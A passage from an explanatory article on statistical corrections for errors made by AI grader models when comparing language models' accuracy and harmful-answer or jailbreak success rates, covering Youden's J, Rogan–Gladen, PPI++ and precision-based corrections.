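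The graders' errors differed greatly between the two models. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers (its sensitivity) but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. It rejected only 40% of Qwen's incorrect answers (its specificity) and 35% of Gemma 3's. Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, was therefore 0.38 for Qwen (interval 0.28 to 0.49) and 0.09 for Gemma 3 (−0.06 to 0.25). Dividing the raw difference of −12.7 by Qwen's J gives the reversed result of about −33.

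The published rates imply that each grader rejected 49 of Gemma 3's 193 correct answers in the calibration set. The cause may be how Gemma 3 wrote out its reasoning, since a quirk of one grader would be unlikely to produce the same count in the other.

PPI++ recovered the right sign but overstated the difference, and with Mistral Large its interval lay entirely above the true value. Most of this error seems to come from an unlucky draw of calibration questions. The same published rates imply that Gemma 3 answered 193 of the 239 calibration questions correctly and Qwen 163, a difference of 12.6 points, compared with 4.8 on the test questions. PPI++ starts from the labelled answers, and a grader with a J of 0.09 provides too little information to move the estimate far from what those answers show.

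### Mathematics and two other subjects

Sharing the calibration looked much safer for the mathematics questions. Gemma 3 led Qwen by only 0.3 points. Mistral Large had a J of 0.40 on Gemma 3 and 0.52 on Qwen, and the interval for the difference (−0.25 to +0.02) included zero. A researcher could have taken this as a reason to share the calibration.

The shared correction still gave a difference of −8.9 points (−15.6 to −3.0), which was further from the truth than the raw score of −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6). PPI++ gave −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9), which is consistent with the true near tie. With Gemma 4 31B as the grader, J was 0.64 and 0.67, but the shared correction again wrongly favoured Qwen, at −5.7 points (−10.6 to −1.0).

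Fiedler derives the error that comes from applying model B's error rates to model A. With each Δ meaning A's value minus B's, and θ meaning A's true rate, it is

[θ × Δsensitivity − (1 − θ) × Δspecificity] / J of model B.

The bracketed part is the formula for a false change given earlier. Sharing the calibration keeps the whole false change and divides it by J. For Mistral Large in mathematics, the formula gives −5.4 points, which is most of the 7.3 points by which the shared correction underestimated Gemma 3's accuracy.

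In engineering, the difference in J obscured a clear difference in Mistral Large's specificity, which was 0.64 on Gemma 3 and 0.80 on Qwen. A small, opposite difference in sensitivity partly offset it, and the interval for the difference in J included zero (−0.25 to +0.04). The true difference in accuracy was 1.2 points, but the raw scores gave 9.3 points and the shared correction gave 20.8, with an interval from 12.2 to 31.9.

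Law shows that a very inaccurate grader can still produce an accurate comparison. Mistral Large's raw scores put the two models' accuracy at 72% and 70%, when the true figures were 33% and 31%. The raw difference of 2.5 points nearly matched the true difference of 2.6 because the two errors happened to cancel.

Fiedler advises researchers to report sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, and the difference in J between models, all with intervals. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, that is a strong warning against sharing. But an interval that includes zero does not mean sharing is safe, as mathematics and engineering show. This check cancels much of the labelling saved by sharing, because estimating each model's J requires labels from that model.

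The study measured accuracy rather than safety, and it compared models from different developers rather than two sizes of one family. Harmful answers are usually rare in safety tests, while correct answers were common in biology, so differences in specificity would matter more in safety tests. The results show how badly a shared correction can go wrong, but not how often this happens in studies of how harm varies with model size.

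### What each method assumes about the models

The published methods differ mainly in what they assume about a grader's errors. Lee and colleagues assume that the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on the answer's true label, which is right or wrong in their tests and would be harmful or harmless in a safety test. If that holds, a researcher can estimate the error rates on a small model and reuse them on a large one, even if the large one is far safer. In their simulations, the true rate in the calibration set ranged from 25% to 75% while the test rate stayed at 50%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate remained unbiased, but prediction-powered inference became biased because its labelled answers no longer represented the test set.

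Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style or type of prompt could break their assumption. They suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long answers, correcting within each group and combining the results. This would work in the first example, where the uneven error came entirely from the mix of curt refusals (specificity 0.98) and long ones (0.70). Among 1,000 answers from the large model, suppose the 200 harmful ones are all long, as are 656 of the 800 harmless ones. The scorer flags 377 of these 856 long answers, or 44%, and the correction gives

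(0.44 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.23,

which is about 200 harmful answers, the true number. The same error rates also give the right answer for the small model. The method fails if the models differ in some other way that affects the grader.

Chen and colleagues require the labelled answers to be a random draw from the same pool as the unlabelled ones. Each model therefore needs its own labels, but the method does not assume that errors match across models. Their data illustrate why this is safer. GPT-5.2's J was 0.46 when it compared Claude Opus 4's answers with Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and 0.14 when it compared them with Qwen3-235B's. Each figure is based on fewer than 50 labels, so the true difference could be smaller, but a researcher could not safely have used one figure for both comparisons.

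Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) take the third approach in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. They also use human labels on responses from the model under test, but they estimate the harmful rate, the sensitivity and the false positive rate together, choosing the combination that best explains all the human labels and grader verdicts. They restrict the sensitivity and false positive rate to ranges that the labels make plausible, which prevents absurd estimates of either when there are few labels.

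Using ranges adds the assumption that they contain the true values. If researchers fix the error rates at wrong values, collecting more answers does not remove the resulting bias. Shen and colleagues show that, as with uneven error, a mistake in the false positive rate matters more than an equal mistake in sensitivity when harm is rare.

Unlike Fiedler, they tested their method on safety data. They estimated how often Alpaca-7B, an older open model, gave unsafe answers, using Llama-3.3-70B as the grader. The mean squared error, the average squared distance from the true rate, was about 9% lower than with the best alternatives. A version that grouped answers by the grader's confidence and estimated error rates for each group reduced it by more than 30% when labels were few. They did not test the method on comparisons between models. Using the ranges from a different model size would again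 require assuming that errors match across sizes.

### Multiplying by precision

Some jailbreak researchers use a simpler correction, multiplying the attack success rate by the grader's precision (the share of its flags that are correct). *A Coin Flip for Safety* does this, and Gao recommends that papers report the corrected rate next to the raw rate.

Multiplying by precision removes the false alarms and leaves only the harmful answers that the grader caught. The corrected figure is therefore

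p × precision = θ × sensitivity.

It equals the true rate only if the grader misses no harmful answers. Gao's four graders illustrate this on the HarmBench answers described earlier, about 45% of which were harmful. The rates below are calculated from the published precision and sensitivity.

| Grader | Sensitivity | Measured rate | After multiplying by precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 97% | 53% | 44% |
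| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 3.0% | 2.7% |

The correction brings the HarmBench grader's score close to the true rate, because that grader mostly errs by flagging harmless responses. It moves the other three graders' scores further from the true rate, because their main error is missing harmful responses. Gao notes that a precision correction does not fix low sensitivity.

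A trend can stay hidden for the same reason. In the invented example, harm doubled from 10% to 20% while sensitivity fell from 0.90 to 0.50, and the measured rates were 13.5% and 14%. Multiplying each rate by that model's precision gives 9% and 10%, so the doubling still looks like almost no change.

Precision measured on one model is also a poor basis for correcting another model's score, even when the grader's error rates are the same for both. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, precision is 82% for a model whose true rate is 20% and 49% for one whose true rate is 5%. Multiplying the second model's flagged rate by 82% would give 7.6%, while using its own precision gives 4.5%.

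Studies that make many attempts at each request need a further adjustment, because they count requests, while sensitivity, specificity and precision usually describe single answers. Nguyen and colleagues therefore argue that validation has to cover the complete procedure for selecting and combining answers. Suppose a jailbreak truly succeeds on 10% of requests, and the grader catches every real success but wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers. Over 50 attempts, as in the earlier calculation, it would wrongly flag 39.5% of the remaining requests, for a measured rate of about 46%. Correcting this rate with the specificity for single answers, 0.99, gives 45%, while using the specificity for whole requests, 0.605, gives the true rate of 10%.

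### When to label more answers or claim less

A correction is worth making only if it gives a better estimate than the human labels it requires would give on their own. Lee and colleagues work out when the Rogan–Gladen correction meets this condition, assuming the grader can score unlimited extra answers. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the minimum for both is as follows.

| True harmful rate | Sensitivity and specificity needed |
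|---|---|
| 50% | 85% |
| 20% | 89% |
| 5% | 96% |
| 1% | 99% |

The threshold is highest where harm is rare. Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on human preferences between chatbot answers. None met the threshold, though the stronger ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came close. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, a different benchmark.

The choice of method changes how many labels a study needs. In the first example, researchers using human labels alone would need to label about 490 randomly chosen answers per model to measure the gap between the two models to within 5 points. With unlimited grader scores as well, PPI++ would cut that to about 255, while Rogan–Gladen would raise it to about 730. Rogan–Gladen needs fewer labels if researchers can sample harmful and harmless answers separately and label more of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty.

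When the interval for a model's J includes zero, as it did for Gemma 3 in biology with Mistral Large, the grader may be no better than chance on that model's answers. No formula can then recover the rate from its scores, so the researchers need more labels or a different grader. If they can get neither, they can report the rate from the labels they have, with its wide interval. Fiedler warns against trying several corrections and keeping the one with the most favourable result.

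When two models' scores are nearly tied, only a weaker claim is justified even if J is high, because a small remaining bias can determine which model seems safer. The mathematics results would have supported saying that the two models were within several points of each other, but not ranking them.

A study with too few labels to correct its trend can still report how much the scoring error would have to differ between models to explain it. In the first example, assuming a true rate of 20% and constant sensitivity, a specificity 20 points lower on the large model would explain the entire measured rise of 16 points. To explain a rise of 60 points, specificity would have to be 75 points lower, which is much less likely.
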